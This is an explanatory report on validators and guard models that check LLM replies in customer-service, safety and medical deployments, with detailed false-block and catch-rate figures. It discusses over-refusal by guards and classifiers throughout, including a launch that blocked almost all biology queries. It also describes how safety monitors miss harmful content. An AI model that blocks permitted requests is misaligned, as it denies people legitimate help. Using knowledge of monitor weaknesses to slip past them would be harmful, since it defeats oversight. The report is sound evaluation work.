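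In a separate test, two outside model judges gave single rewrites an average of 3.98 out of 4 for safety, so the rewrites probably did not pass just because the checker missed unsafe content. But the judges rated only about 77% of the rewrites good overall, because they also considered whether a rewrite kept the legitimate information and helped with the harmless part of the request. Helpfulness averaged 2.84. Even when the pass rate is high, many repaired replies may therefore be safe but unhelpful, and an operator should have people read a sample of them.

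### Revising without outside evidence

The repair loop developed from methods such as Self-Refine, in which a model critiques and rewrites its own answer without a validator or new information. Because the model reads the answer while judging it, it may accept the same faulty reasoning again.

Dhuliawala and colleagues designed Chain-of-Verification to reduce factual errors in lists and longer texts. The model writes an answer and then a few questions that would test the facts in it. In the strictest version, it answers each question in a separate call, without seeing the original answer, and then writes a final version that takes the results into account. If a draft claimed that a museum opened in 1897, the model would have to answer "When did the museum open?" from scratch.

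Revision can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured how often this happened when 29 open-weight models reconsidered their answers without new evidence on reading comprehension, arithmetic and causal reasoning tasks. Accuracy fell after revision in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of the 28 in reading comprehension.

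Whether revision helps depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *h* the share of right answers that it breaks, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*

Two of Zhang's results illustrate the formula. On arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B started with just 17% of its answers right. It fixed 35% of its wrong answers and broke 19% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose by 25.5 points. On reading comprehension, the larger Llama 3.1 70B started with 89% right. It also fixed 35% of its wrong answers and broke only 5% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it had many more right answers to break than wrong ones to fix.

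A working service is more like the second case, since most of its drafts are presumably acceptable. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts break a rule, and rewriting fixes half of the bad drafts but spoils 4% of the good ones. Rewriting all 1,000 would fix 25 and spoil 38, a net loss of 13 good drafts. If a validator first flags 40 of the bad drafts and wrongly flags 95 good ones, rewriting only the flagged drafts would fix 20 and spoil about four. That is a net gain of about 16, even though most of the flagged drafts were good.

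The wording of the revision request also affects accuracy. Zhang tried five revision prompts with 11 models on the reading task, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral prompt, which told the model not to change its answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it, lowered it least. Prompts that pushed harder for a change made more additional answers wrong than right. A repair prompt should therefore state the fault and ask the model to keep everything else, without implying that the whole draft is suspect.

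These results come from open-weight models, and Zhang has verified the item-by-item records for only two of the 82 combinations. A validator with access to an order record also gives the model information that Zhang's models lacked, so repair should work better in a service.

### Detection and repeated rounds

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) compared the two older ways of checking in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, testing eight models on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. In the first, as in Self-Refine, the model judged its answer with the answer in view. In the second, borrowed from Chain-of-Verification, the model answered test questions independently and then compared the results with its original answer. The table gives catch rates and false-block rates for the first check of each answer.

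| | Answer in view: caught | Answer in view: false blocks | Independent questions: caught | Independent questions: false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 77% | 57% | 54% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 21% | 3% | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88% | 8% | 85% | 4% |
| All eight models | 55% | 11% | 59% | 11% |

Overall, independent questions raised the catch rate from 55% to 59% without adding false blocks, but the effect varied widely between models. Qwen 2.5 14B, which had approved nearly everything, caught more than twice as many errors. The two GPT-OSS models, the best checkers in the study, caught slightly fewer errors but also blocked fewer good answers. An operator with a strong judge might still prefer independent questions for their lower false-block rate.

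Samanta and colleagues found that false alarms became more common when models checked repeatedly with the answer in view. The models wrongly flagged 11% of correct answers on the first check, but 25% over all rounds combined. Part of the increase is probably because answers that pass leave the loop, so the correct answers that remain include many that the model has already misjudged once. A flag in the fifth round is therefore weaker evidence of an error than a flag in the first, which is another reason to set a low limit on rounds.

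In those runs, the loop corrected 10.8% of the answers that were initially wrong and broke 3.9% of those that were right. Samanta and colleagues present this as a net benefit, and for their difficult questions it was. But by Zhang's formula, a loop with those rates lowers accuracy once more than about 73% of first answers are right, and a customer-service bot should be well above that level. An operator can't adopt 73% as a threshold, because the bot's errors and checks would be different, but a loop that helps on hard problems can evidently lower accuracy on easy ones.

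The models did much better when an answer key identified which answers were wrong. Samanta and colleagues had each model write its reasoning in separate steps, find the first faulty one, and restart from just before it. With the answer key, this raised accuracy by 15 to 31 points. A model that restarted from a point before the first error was 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer as one that left the error in place. In one geometry problem, the mistake was in step 3, but the model identified step 4 as the first error, kept step 3, and got another wrong answer. It solved the problem only after discarding step 3 as well.

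A short support reply rarely has a chain of reasoning like this, but one mistake in it can still lead to another. Suppose a draft misreads the order, says that the boots have passed inspection, and therefore promises a refund by Friday. If the validator flags only the promise, the mistake about the inspection remains in the draft.

Samanta and colleagues also tested giving the model the reasons from its own check when it rewrote. With independent questions, this raised GPT-OSS-120B's gain from 12 points to 22, but it turned Llama 3B's gain of 3 points into a slight loss. Weak models may write poor explanations that then mislead them. GPT-OSS wrote its original answers with its private reasoning turned off, so some of its large gain may have come from the extra chance to reason.

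### Can a correction step avoid breaking good answers?

*Compile, Don't Memorize* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Context Compilation Architecture, a system for long documents full of rules that has a cautious correction step. A model first turns the document into a structured list of rules, exact terms and format requirements, then writes small programs that check some of these requirements. For each question, the model drafts an answer with the list in its context, and the programs check the draft.

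If the programs find fewer than two violations, the system sends the draft unchanged. If they find two or more, the system gives the model the list of violations and instructs it to fix only those. The corrected version replaces the draft unless it is empty.

In one test case, the model runs a cloud provider's response to an outage, and a user asks it to switch to ordinary chat. The rules require it to ignore the request, continue with the diagnostic steps, and log that it did so. With a plain prompt, the model did what the user asked. With the full system, the programs found four violations in the first draft, and the corrected answer met all 13 criteria.

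Qi and colleagues require two violations because a single finding may be a false alarm. They also call false alarms "catastrophic" in the prompt for writing the checking programs, since they lead the model to fix things that aren't broken. But the threshold also lets through every draft with a single real violation. That would be a poor rule for the shoe shop, where one wrong refund date can cause a complaint. The shop could instead act on any serious violation and apply the threshold only to minor ones, such as a missing greeting.

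The system's main test was CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks in which an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. The table shows the results when Qi and colleagues ran the system on the model Kimi K2.5 with parts removed.

| Version | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 406 (21.4%) |
| Without correction | 382 (20.1%) |
| Without checking or correction | 372 (19.6%) |
| Without the list of rules in the drafting prompt | 348 (18.3%) |
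| Plain prompt | 292 (15.4%) |

Correction let the system pass 24 more tasks. The system corrected 61.7% of its drafts, or about 1,170, so it gained roughly two passes per hundred corrections. Correction also accounted for about 40% of the tokens the system processed for each question. Showing the model a clear list of rules before it wrote took less processing and helped more, much as added instructions helped more than added checks in the in-car contest.

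Even the 24 tasks may be partly due to chance. The version without correction ran the checking programs but did not use their findings, yet it passed ten more tasks than the version with no checks. Since the findings could not have changed its answers, the difference probably comes from variation in the drafting or the grading.

In Qi and colleagues' system, a correction can break a draft that was fine. A checking program may flag something that wasn't wrong, or the model may change more than its instructions allow. The system never runs its checking programs on the corrected version, so any non-empty text can replace the draft. Qi and colleagues claim that correction can "never silently break an otherwise-correct response" because the system keeps the draft when a correction is empty. This protects only against empty corrections, and an audit of the results for four models found just 12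 empty outputs.

The ablation can't settle the question because it gives only the net result. A gain of 24 could mean that correction fixed 24 answers and broke none, or that it fixed 124 and broke 100. The paper does not report how many drafts would have passed before correction but failed after it.

Another of its results shows that the full system fails some tasks that the plain prompt passes. Qi and colleagues compared the two using McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one passed and the other failed. If the system alone passed *b* tasks and the plain prompt alone passed *c*, the test statistic is (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*). Its value was 6.00. The system passed 406 tasks and the plain prompt passed 292, so *b* − *c* was 114. This makes *b* + *c* about 361, so *b* is about 237 and *c* about 124. The full system therefore failed about 124 of the 292 tasks that the plain prompt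 passed. Correction may not have caused any of these failures, since the list of rules also changed the drafts and some answers may have differed by chance. Showing that correction never breaks a good draft would require a direct count of drafts that passed before correction and failed after it.

Running the programs again and keeping whichever version has fewer violations would be an improvement, but it would still miss damage to anything the programs don't check, such as a true sentence that the model dropped while fixing a format error. Revision is only certain to do no damage if it changes nothing. In one of Zhang's tests, which came close to this, OLMo-3-7B had instructions to keep its arithmetic answer unless it found a definite contradiction. Revision broke none of its 533 right answers, but it also fixed none of its 786 wrong ones.

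### Handing the conversation to a person

Escalation ends the loop when rewriting has failed. g-AMIE, the version of Google's medical system with a separate guardrail agent, stops after three attempts, and the delivery company DoorDash also hands conversations over to people. *Hybrid AI Patterns* lets a stronger model take over before a person does. This can help if the first model couldn't follow the rules, but not if the reply depends on missing information, such as when a refund will be issued for a pair of boots that hasn't been inspected.

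The share of drafts that reach this stage depends heavily on whether an acceptable automatic reply exists. In Bei and colleagues' system, almost none did, because a harmful reply can nearly always be made harmless. Intercom escalated 19% of its test cases, mostly because the help content lacked the answer and rewriting could not supply it.

An operator could therefore have the validator distinguish between a draft that contradicts the sources, which should be rewritten, and a question that the sources don't cover. For such a question, the system can say at once that it doesn't know and offer to fetch a person, so the customer doesn't wait through two more rounds. If the system gives that person the failed draft, it should include the validator's reasons, or a busy employee may still send the promise of Friday.

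## How often are good answers blocked, and when is that worth it?

When a validator wrongly flags a good draft, the system rewrites it, refuses to answer or escalates the case. The customer waits longer and may get a worse answer. Most measurements of how often this happens come from guard models that look for harmful content, such as hate speech or help with crimes. These measurements show what raises or lowers the false-block rate, but a shop with a rule about refund dates can't assume its own rate will be the same.

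### Replies in harmless conversations

*PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a guard that reads a model's internal states while the model is writing. Its developers compared six variants with other guards on two collections of harmless conversations. Alpaca consists of short instructions and answers that a language model generated as training material, and WildChat contains real users' conversations with ChatGPT.

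They also used two sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous: XSTest, written by people, and OR-Bench, generated by language models. XSTest includes a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The table gives the share of harmless replies that each guard blocked. It leaves out user messages, which the guards judged separately.

| | Alpaca | WildChat | Average of these two | XSTest | OR-Bench |
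|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.35% | 1.43% | 0.89% | 0.38% | 0.24% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.12% | 1.94% | 1.03% | 0.76% | 0.13% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 0.15% | 4.16% | 2.16% | 0.71% | 1.25% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.46% | 3.94% | 2.20% | 1.81% | 1.44% |
| PGuard, six variants | 0.14–0.24% | 4.43–5.44% | 2.32–2.80% | 1.38–2.43% | 6.52–12.33% |
| PolyGuard | 1.15% | 10.42% | 5.79% | 21.75% | 1.01% |

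PGuard's variants blocked about one Alpaca reply in 500 and one WildChat reply in 20. Their averages of 2.3% to 2.8% weight the two collections equally, so they don't reflect the rate for either one. If nine-tenths of a service's traffic resembled Alpaca and one-tenth resembled WildChat, the variant with the lowest average would block about 0.6% of good replies.

The first four guards in the table blocked a larger share of replies in WildChat than in either set of tricky, dangerous-sounding prompts, so a guard's rate on XSTest can't be treated as a ceiling for ordinary use. A likely reason is that the answer to a question about killing a Python process is obviously about software, even if the question sounds violent. Real users ask for crime fiction, medical details and political arguments, and harmless answers to these requests can still resemble something a guard should block.

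Labeling errors may also account for some of the WildChat figure. If a few of the conversations labeled "harmless" are actually harmful, a guard that correctly flags them gets a worse score.

### Harmless replies among harmful ones

False-block rates rise sharply when the test material is harder. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on a benchmark named TRACE, which is unrelated to the in-car assistant of the same name. They took harmful prompts from S-Eval, which disguises harmful requests in ten ways, and harmless ones from WildChat. Four models answered the prompts, two of them ordinary and two of them copies edited to stop them refusing. Three other language models labelled each reply by majority vote, and people settled cases where the models could not point to evidence in the text.

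This produced 5,000 replies, of which 45% were harmful. Most guards leaned heavily one way or the other:

| Lean | Guards |
|---|---|
| Blocked too much: false-block rate far above the rate of missed errors | Both sizes of ShieldGemma, LlamaGuard-2 |
| Missed too much: rate of missed errors far above the false-block rate | LlamaGuard-1, LlamaGuard-3-8B, LlamaGuard-4, WildGuard, NemotronGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B |

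WildGuard had the lowest average false-block rate on Alpaca and WildChat, but its results on TRACE suggest that this is partly because it approves too much.

The most balanced guard on replies in TRACE was YuFeng-XGuard-8B, which missed 10.60% of the harmful ones and blocked 14.76% of the harmless ones. *PGuard* reports that the same model blocked 0.15% of replies in Alpaca and 4.16% in WildChat. The guard's false-block rate can therefore vary about a hundredfold, depending on which harmless replies are used to test it. Some of the harmless replies in TRACE refuse harmful requests or warn about them, and these repeat much of the vocabulary that a guard is meant to detect. The two teams may also have set the model up differently.

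Wu and colleagues describe a case in which a harmless question about finance was answered with a general overview of investment products. gpt-oss-safeguard-20B mistakenly flagged the reply as unqualified financial advice. Such a mistake would matter to a bank or a clinic. A rule such as "give no individual diagnosis" could cause the same confusion, because general information about shingles and a diagnosis of shingles share most of their words.

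The traffic of ordinary services differs from all of these test sets. A shop's customers rarely ask about anything violent, so a guard against harmful content will probably block few of the shop's replies. But many customers ask about refunds, so a validator with a refund rule has to make a fine distinction in a large share of the replies it checks. That validator's false-block rate could be higher than any in the table for WildChat. To find out, the shop has to run the validator on a sample of its own replies that staff have judged acceptable.

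Measuring a low false-block rate takes a large sample of good replies. If a validator blocks none of 300 good replies, its false-block rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 good replies with no false blocks.

### Judging the reply instead of the request

Many services screen the user's message and refuse to answer if it looks dangerous. Li and Zhan argue in *Safe Responses Matter* (2026) that this screening is the main cause of needless refusals, because a model often responds to a worrying request with a refusal or a sensible warning. In those cases, blocking the request prevents a harmless reply.

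Their own guard, OutGuard, is designed to predict whether the reply will be harmful from the internal states of a model that handles both pictures and text. It takes a majority vote of small classifiers, each attached to one layer of the model. An operator that rents a model through another company's interface usually can't access these states, so it would need a guard that works from text.

Li and Zhan took harmless questions from GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, and harmful ones from two collections built for safety tests. They trained OutGuard on 2,000 of these picture-text pairs and tested it on the remaining 694. A second test used material from other collections. Five language models voted on whether each reply was harmful. XSTest contains only text, so Li and Zhan used an image generator to make a matching picture for each prompt. The table shows the share of harmless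 cases that each guard blocked while protecting LLaVA 1.6.

| | Same sources as the training data | Other sources | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoD, which judges the request | 62.5% | 82.2% | 88.4% |
| LoD, retrained to predict harmful replies | 11.2% | 27.9% | 70.8% |
| ProGuard, which reads the finished reply | 64.8% | 68.4% | 77.6% |
| OutGuard | 7.5% | 20.8% | 58.4% |

OutGuard blocked the fewest harmless cases in every column, but the two LoD rows are better evidence for the argument because they use the same method. Retraining it on labels for replies cut false blocks from 62.5% to 11.2%. The comparison is still imperfect, since the retrained version also learned from examples drawn from the same sources as the first test. Retraining also increased the share of harmful replies missed on that test, from 0.3% to 9.5%.

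ProGuard already read finished replies, yet it blocked about two-thirds of the harmless cases. Reading the reply evidently isn't enough if the guard judges it poorly. OutGuard's rates were also too high for a public service. It blocked more than half of the XSTest cases, and 63.2% when it protected a different model, Qwen 3.5.

*PGuard* tests Li and Zhan's argument more directly, because most of the guards it compares judged both requests and replies. On XSTest, PGuard's variants flagged between 10% and 18% of the harmless requests but only 1.4% to 2.4% of the replies. On WildChat, they flagged 7.0% to 9.6% of the messages and 4.4% to 5.4% of the replies, while Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged 13.0% of the messages and 3.9% of the replies. Of the guards that judged both sides of WildChat, only NExT-Guard flagged a larger share of replies than of messages. Checking drafts therefore seems to cause fewer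 false alarms than screening messages, so a false-alarm rate measured on messages is a poor guide to a validator's. PGuard's average for harmless messages across Alpaca and WildChat is 3.7% to 5.1%, well above its average for replies.

### Anthropic's figures from live traffic

Anthropic has published refusal figures for classifiers that guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trains these classifiers on examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

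The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) checked the user's message with one classifier and the reply with another. On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Anthropic noted that the increase was not statistically significant, so 5,000 conversations were too few to measure the effect precisely.

The system that replaced it reads each reply together with the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage design. A probe, which is a detector that reads Claude's internal states and needs very little compute, checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The two scores are then combined to decide the outcome. During December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow deployment", where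 the system's decisions were recorded but not acted on. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000.

The probe can often flag harmless exchanges without each mistake causing a refusal, because suspicious exchanges go to a second check first. That check cleared over 99% of the exchanges the probe flagged.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a 0.05% refusal rate on harmless queries and describes it as an 87% drop from the original system. But the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged, including any it flagged correctly, so false blocks make up at most 0.05% of traffic. The 87% compares a share of queries with a share of conversations, and a conversation can contain many queries. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design on live traffic, it refused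 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop about a third.

These rates are far below PGuard's 2.3% to 2.8%, but Anthropic's classifiers cover only a few subjects that rarely come up in conversations, such as nerve agents, while PGuard covers 29 categories of risk. Most customer-service validators will cover more common subjects.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A false-block rate of 2.5% sounds small, but it applies to every good draft, and nearly all drafts are good. Let *p* be the base rate (the share of drafts that break a rule), *r* the catch rate and *f* the false-block rate. The validator correctly flags *pr* of all drafts and wrongly flags (1 − *p*)*f*. The share of flags that are right is therefore:

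*pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The table shows this calculation for 10,000 drafts and a validator that catches 80% of bad drafts and blocks 2.5% of good ones. The first row uses the proportion of harmful replies in the TRACE benchmark. The other rows use proportions closer to what might occur in a working service.

| Base rate | Bad drafts | Caught | Missed | Good drafts blocked | Share of flags that are right |
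|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 4,500 | 3,600 | 900 | about 138 | 96% |
| 2% | 200 | 160 | 40 | 245 | 40% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 16 | 4 | about 250 | 6% |

The validator is equally accurate in all three rows, which differ only in how often drafts break a rule. When one draft in 500 breaks a rule, about 94% of the flags are false alarms, and staff who review them may well stop reading carefully.

A validator's flags are more often correct on tests with many harmful replies than in traffic with few. On TRACE, 83% of the replies that YuFeng-XGuard-8B flagged were harmful. If only 2% of replies were harmful, the same catch rate and false-block rate would lower that figure to 11%. An operator reading a benchmark should therefore use the catch rate and false-block rate, and ignore the share of correct flags unless its own traffic has a similar proportion of harmful replies.

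When bad drafts are rare, catching more of them does little to raise the share of flags that are correct. If 0.2% of drafts are bad, catching all of them would raise that share only from 6% to 7%. Cutting the false-block rate from 2.5% to 0.25% would raise it to 39%. For half of the flags to be correct, the validator could block no more than about 0.16% of good drafts.

The number of flags is also a poor measure of how many bad drafts the model writes. Between the last two rows of the table, the number of flagged drafts falls only from 405 to about 266, although the base rate falls to a tenth of its previous value. An operator who watches only the number of flags could mistake a large improvement in the model for a modest one. Staff can estimate how many flags are right by judging a sample of flagged drafts, but they also need to check a sample of released drafts to find missed errors.

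### Several checks on one draft

Many systems run more than one check on a draft and block it if it fails any of them. Suppose ten checks each block 1% of good drafts, and their mistakes are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another. A good draft then passes all ten with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so together the checks block 9.6% of good drafts.

The share of good drafts blocked grows quickly as checks are added. Guard models did better when researchers gave them one rule at a time, but a shop that did this with forty rules could block 33% of its good drafts if each check independently blocked 1%. To keep the total for ten independent checks below 1%, each would have to block no more than about 0.1%.

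Real checks aren't independent, because the same features of a draft tend to cause errors in several of them. A reply that quotes a customer's angry language may fail both a tone check and an abuse check. If the shop's record is out of date, every check that relies on it will be wrong at once. Checkers built on similar models also make similar mistakes, which is why a panel of nine leading models was worth only about two independent votes.

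Cunningham and colleagues found that two classifiers that were separate language models ranked test conversations more alike than a classifier and a probe did, even though all of them learned from similar examples. Adding the probe to a classifier also improved detection more than adding a second classifier. The test conversations were attempts to get harmful information, so the result mainly concerns attempts that both detectors miss. But it suggests that a second check helps most when it works differently from the first.

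When any check can stop a draft, fewer good drafts are blocked if the checks make the same mistakes. If all ten checks wrongly flagged the same drafts, they would block 1% of good drafts instead of 9.6%. But checks that similar probably also miss the same errors, so running ten would catch few more errors than running one.

A system can instead block a reply only when two checks both flag it. *PGuard* reports a test of this on Alpaca, in which a second, slower guard reviewed only the replies that PGuard had flagged. The share of blocked replies fell from 0.215% to 0.056%, or from about 61 replies to 16. This is a clear improvement, but it would have been larger if the two guards' mistakes had been independent. If the second guard had wrongly flagged a random 1% of harmless replies, fewer than one of the 61 would have remained blocked. Unless some of the 16 really were harmful, the two guards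 tended to flag the same harmless replies.

The second guard checks only replies that PGuard flagged, so it can't catch bad replies that PGuard missed. It may also wrongly clear some that PGuard caught. Requiring both guards to agree can therefore lower the catch rate but can't raise it.

### When the false blocks are worth it

A high proportion of false alarms doesn't make a validator a bad idea. People accept smoke detectors that go off over burnt toast because a missed fire is so much worse. Let *L* be the average harm avoided each time the validator catches a bad draft, and *C* the average cost of blocking a good one. Over many drafts, the benefit per draft is *prL* and the cost is (1 − *p*)*fC*, so the validator does more good than harm if:

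*prL* > (1 − *p*)*fC*

Dividing both sides by *prC* gives a form that is easier to use:

*L* / *C* > (1 − *p*)*f* / *pr*

The right-hand side is the number of false blocks for each caught error. In the example with a base rate of 2%, it is 245 / 160, or about 1.5. At 0.2%, it is about 15.6. An operator can then ask whether catching one bad draft is worth blocking 16 good ones. (The condition leaves out the delay and expense of checking every draft, which belong on the cost side too.)

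Suppose a health service uses the rule "give no individual diagnosis" and a shop uses the rule "sound warm". Both validators have the same catch rate and false-block rate as before, and both send flagged drafts to a member of staff, which costs £2 per draft. The sums of money and base rates in this example are invented.

| For 10,000 drafts | Medical rule | Tone rule |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.2% | 2% |
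| Errors caught | 16 | 160 |
| Harm avoided per caught error | £400 | £0.50 |
| Total harm avoided | £6,400 | £80 |
| Good drafts blocked | about 250 | 245 |
| Total cost at £2 each | about £500 | £490 |

The medical check is worth having even though 94% of its flags are wrong. The tone check catches ten times as many errors but still loses money, because a slightly cold reply does little harm.

The second result can reverse if the system handles flagged drafts differently. If it rewrites cold replies automatically, and each needless rewrite costs the shop 10p in computing and lost quality, the false blocks cost £24.50 in total. The tone check is then worth using, provided the rewrites are warmer. A validator that is not worth using with escalation can therefore be worth using with a cheap repair. *L* also depends on the action, since catching an error avoids no harm if the error survives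 the rewrite.

The medical result depends on which good drafts the validator blocks. A validator could wrongly block good advice such as "These can be signs of a stroke. Call an ambulance now." as a diagnosis. If five of the 250 false blocks were urgent warnings like this, and each delay did £2,000 of harm, the false blocks would cost about £10,500, which is more than the £6,400 of harm avoided. An average cost of £2 per false block would then be far too low. A health service should test urgent warnings separately and might exempt them from the rule, or at least have the system show emergency advice while a person reviews the rest of the reply.

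The condition can also mislead an operator that is choosing how strict to make a validator. Suppose a stricter setting raises the medical check's catch rate from 80% to 90% but its false-block rate from 2.5% to 10%. It now avoids £7,200 of harm at a cost of about £2,000, so it easily satisfies the condition. But the net benefit has fallen from about £5,900 to £5,200. The stricter setting catches two more errors, worth £800, and blocks about 750 more good drafts, at a cost of about £1,500. For each step in strictness, the operator has to compare the extra errors caught with the extra good drafts blocked:

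*p* × (increase in *r*) × *L* > (1 − *p*) × (increase in *f*) × *C*

Few operators know *L* accurately, especially when the harm is rare and severe. Anthropic faced an extreme case when it released Claude Fable 5, a model that could give serious help to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knowingly launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. These safeguards cover users' requests as well as the model's replies, so their false blocks don't measure output checks alone. But the reasoning closely follows the condition, under which even a very high false-block rate can be acceptable if *L* is large enough.

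Anthropic also reduced *C*. When a classifier triggered, the system passed the request to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, so someone asking about a blood test still got an answer. The company's alternative was to delay Fable 5 for weeks or months while it improved the classifier, which would have denied the model to everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. The company says it checked that the new classifier still generally reacted to dangerous material, but it gives no catch rate for either version. Without one, an outsider can't tell how much of the reduction came from more accurate classification and how much from a more lenient setting.

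A system may also block less because its rules have changed. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of this drop comes from a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier rules restricted. Blocking those requests was correct under the earlier rules, so that part of the drop doesn't mean that the classifier makes fewer mistakes. The shoe shop could likewise block fewer replies by letting its bot give an estimated refund date, if it decided that customers would prefer an estimate to no date at all.

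## What have trials and deployed services reported?

Few operators publish figures like Anthropic's for live traffic. Most trials and company accounts report how well a whole system performed, so it is unclear how much the validator contributed. The best-documented case is medical.

### Medical advice in 60 simulated consultations

g-AMIE, the guardrailed version of Google's AMIE, interviews a patient by text and leaves the diagnosis and treatment to a doctor. Its dialogue agent has instructions not to give individual medical advice, but worried patients ask for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may supply one. A separate guardrail agent therefore checks every reply before the patient sees it. It looks for a specific diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms or results, and for recommendations tailored to the patient, such as a test, a drug or a change in lifestyle. If it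 finds either, it rewrites the reply, up to three times.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* reports a randomised test in which actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios. Each actor played the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule as g-AMIE against giving individual advice. A single independent doctor then judged whether each consultation contained any.

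| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No individual advice | 54 of 60 (90.0%) | 55 of 60 (91.7%) | 43 of 60 (71.7%) |
| Definitely contained advice | 0 | 3 (5%) | 9 (15%) |

g-AMIE and the nurse practitioners' group differ by one consultation, which is too few to mean anything. The doctors broke the rule more often, but they had no training in the task, and withholding a diagnosis goes against how they normally work. One told a patient who had asked about epilepsy medication in pregnancy that blood tests were on the way, before the supervising doctor had agreed to them. g-AMIE's lapses were milder. In one borderline case, it suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings.

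The study compared g-AMIE with people, so it can't show whether the guardrail agent was the reason g-AMIE kept to the rule. The dialogue agent's own instructions might have been enough in most of the 60 scenarios, or in very few. Finding out would require running the same scenarios with the guardrail agent switched off, and the paper reports no such test.

The appendix gives an accuracy figure for the guardrail's detector. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 older AMIE conversations, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model behind g-AMIE, matched the final labels 95.96% of the time. That is roughly one mistake for every two conversations. The figure doesn't separate advice the detector missed from turns it flagged wrongly. If only 4% of the turns contained advice, a detector that never flagged anything would have scored just as well.

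The figure probably also overstates the detector's performance. The developers tuned the detector's prompt on the same conversations they used to test it, excluding only the 11 turns that appeared in the prompt as examples. All three students agreed on just 80% of turns, and the final labels came from the two who agreed most often. The older AMIE was free to give diagnoses, so its conversations probably contain far more advice than g-AMIE's drafts. The detector may perform differently on the rarer, subtler cases in those drafts.

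Because the rule covers next steps, the guardrail agent might also remove advice to seek emergency care. The paper doesn't report how many replies the agent rewrote or what it removed.

### Doctors as validators

After each interview, g-AMIE drafts a clinical note and a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and next steps. An experienced doctor reads and edits both, then either releases the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The doctor in effect acts as a human validator, and the study compares the drafts before and after this check.

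The doctors released g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. Independent raters judged that the doctors' edits improved the diagnoses in 4 scenarios, made them worse in 13, and made no difference in 43. When the same kind of doctor edited notes by the early-career doctors, the diagnoses improved in 12 scenarios. g-AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with, so the editors had fewer errors to correct and more chances to introduce new ones. Zhang found a similar pattern when models revised answers that were mostly right.

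A lower rating may only mean that two doctors disagreed, and the editors had no training in the task. They did consistently correct details that g-AMIE had invented, which suggests giving human reviewers a specific fault to look for instead of asking them to improve a draft in general.

Another version of AMIE has since talked to real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 people who chatted with it before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, presenting them as matters to discuss with their doctor. A physician watched every chat over a shared screen and could stop it for any of four reasons, including potential clinical harm.

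Nobody had to stop a chat. In three cases the supervisor spoke to the patient during or after it: to rule out a possible emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. (Software that compares dates could have caught the last of these.)

With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were fairly low-risk, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. The study also had no comparison group. It shows that a hospital can run such a service under close supervision, but the supervisors saw each message at the same time as the patient, so the results provide little evidence about checking drafts before they are sent.

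### Two 90% reductions at DoorDash

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation*, describe an early large deployment. DoorDash's bot answers thousands of delivery workers a day, using articles from the company's help pages. Its validator has two layers:

1. Software measures how closely the draft's meaning matches passages in the relevant articles. A close match passes.
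2. If the match is poor, a model judge reads the draft, the articles and the conversation, and checks whether the draft is grounded, coherent and within company policy.

When a draft fails, the system can try again. Problem replies are fairly rare, so the company can also hand those conversations to human agents. Jia and colleagues report that the guardrail cut hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%.

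If nothing else changed, a 90% fall in the errors that reach users means the validator caught 90% of errors. That would be a strong result. A validator that blocked drafts at random would have to block nine in ten to match it, which wouldn't fit the "high level of automation" that the company describes. But Jia and colleagues don't give a false-block rate, and they don't explain how they counted hallucinations or how common hallucinations were before. Among 10,000 replies, a fall from 10% to 1% would prevent 900 bad replies, while a fall from 0.5% to 0.05% would prevent 45.

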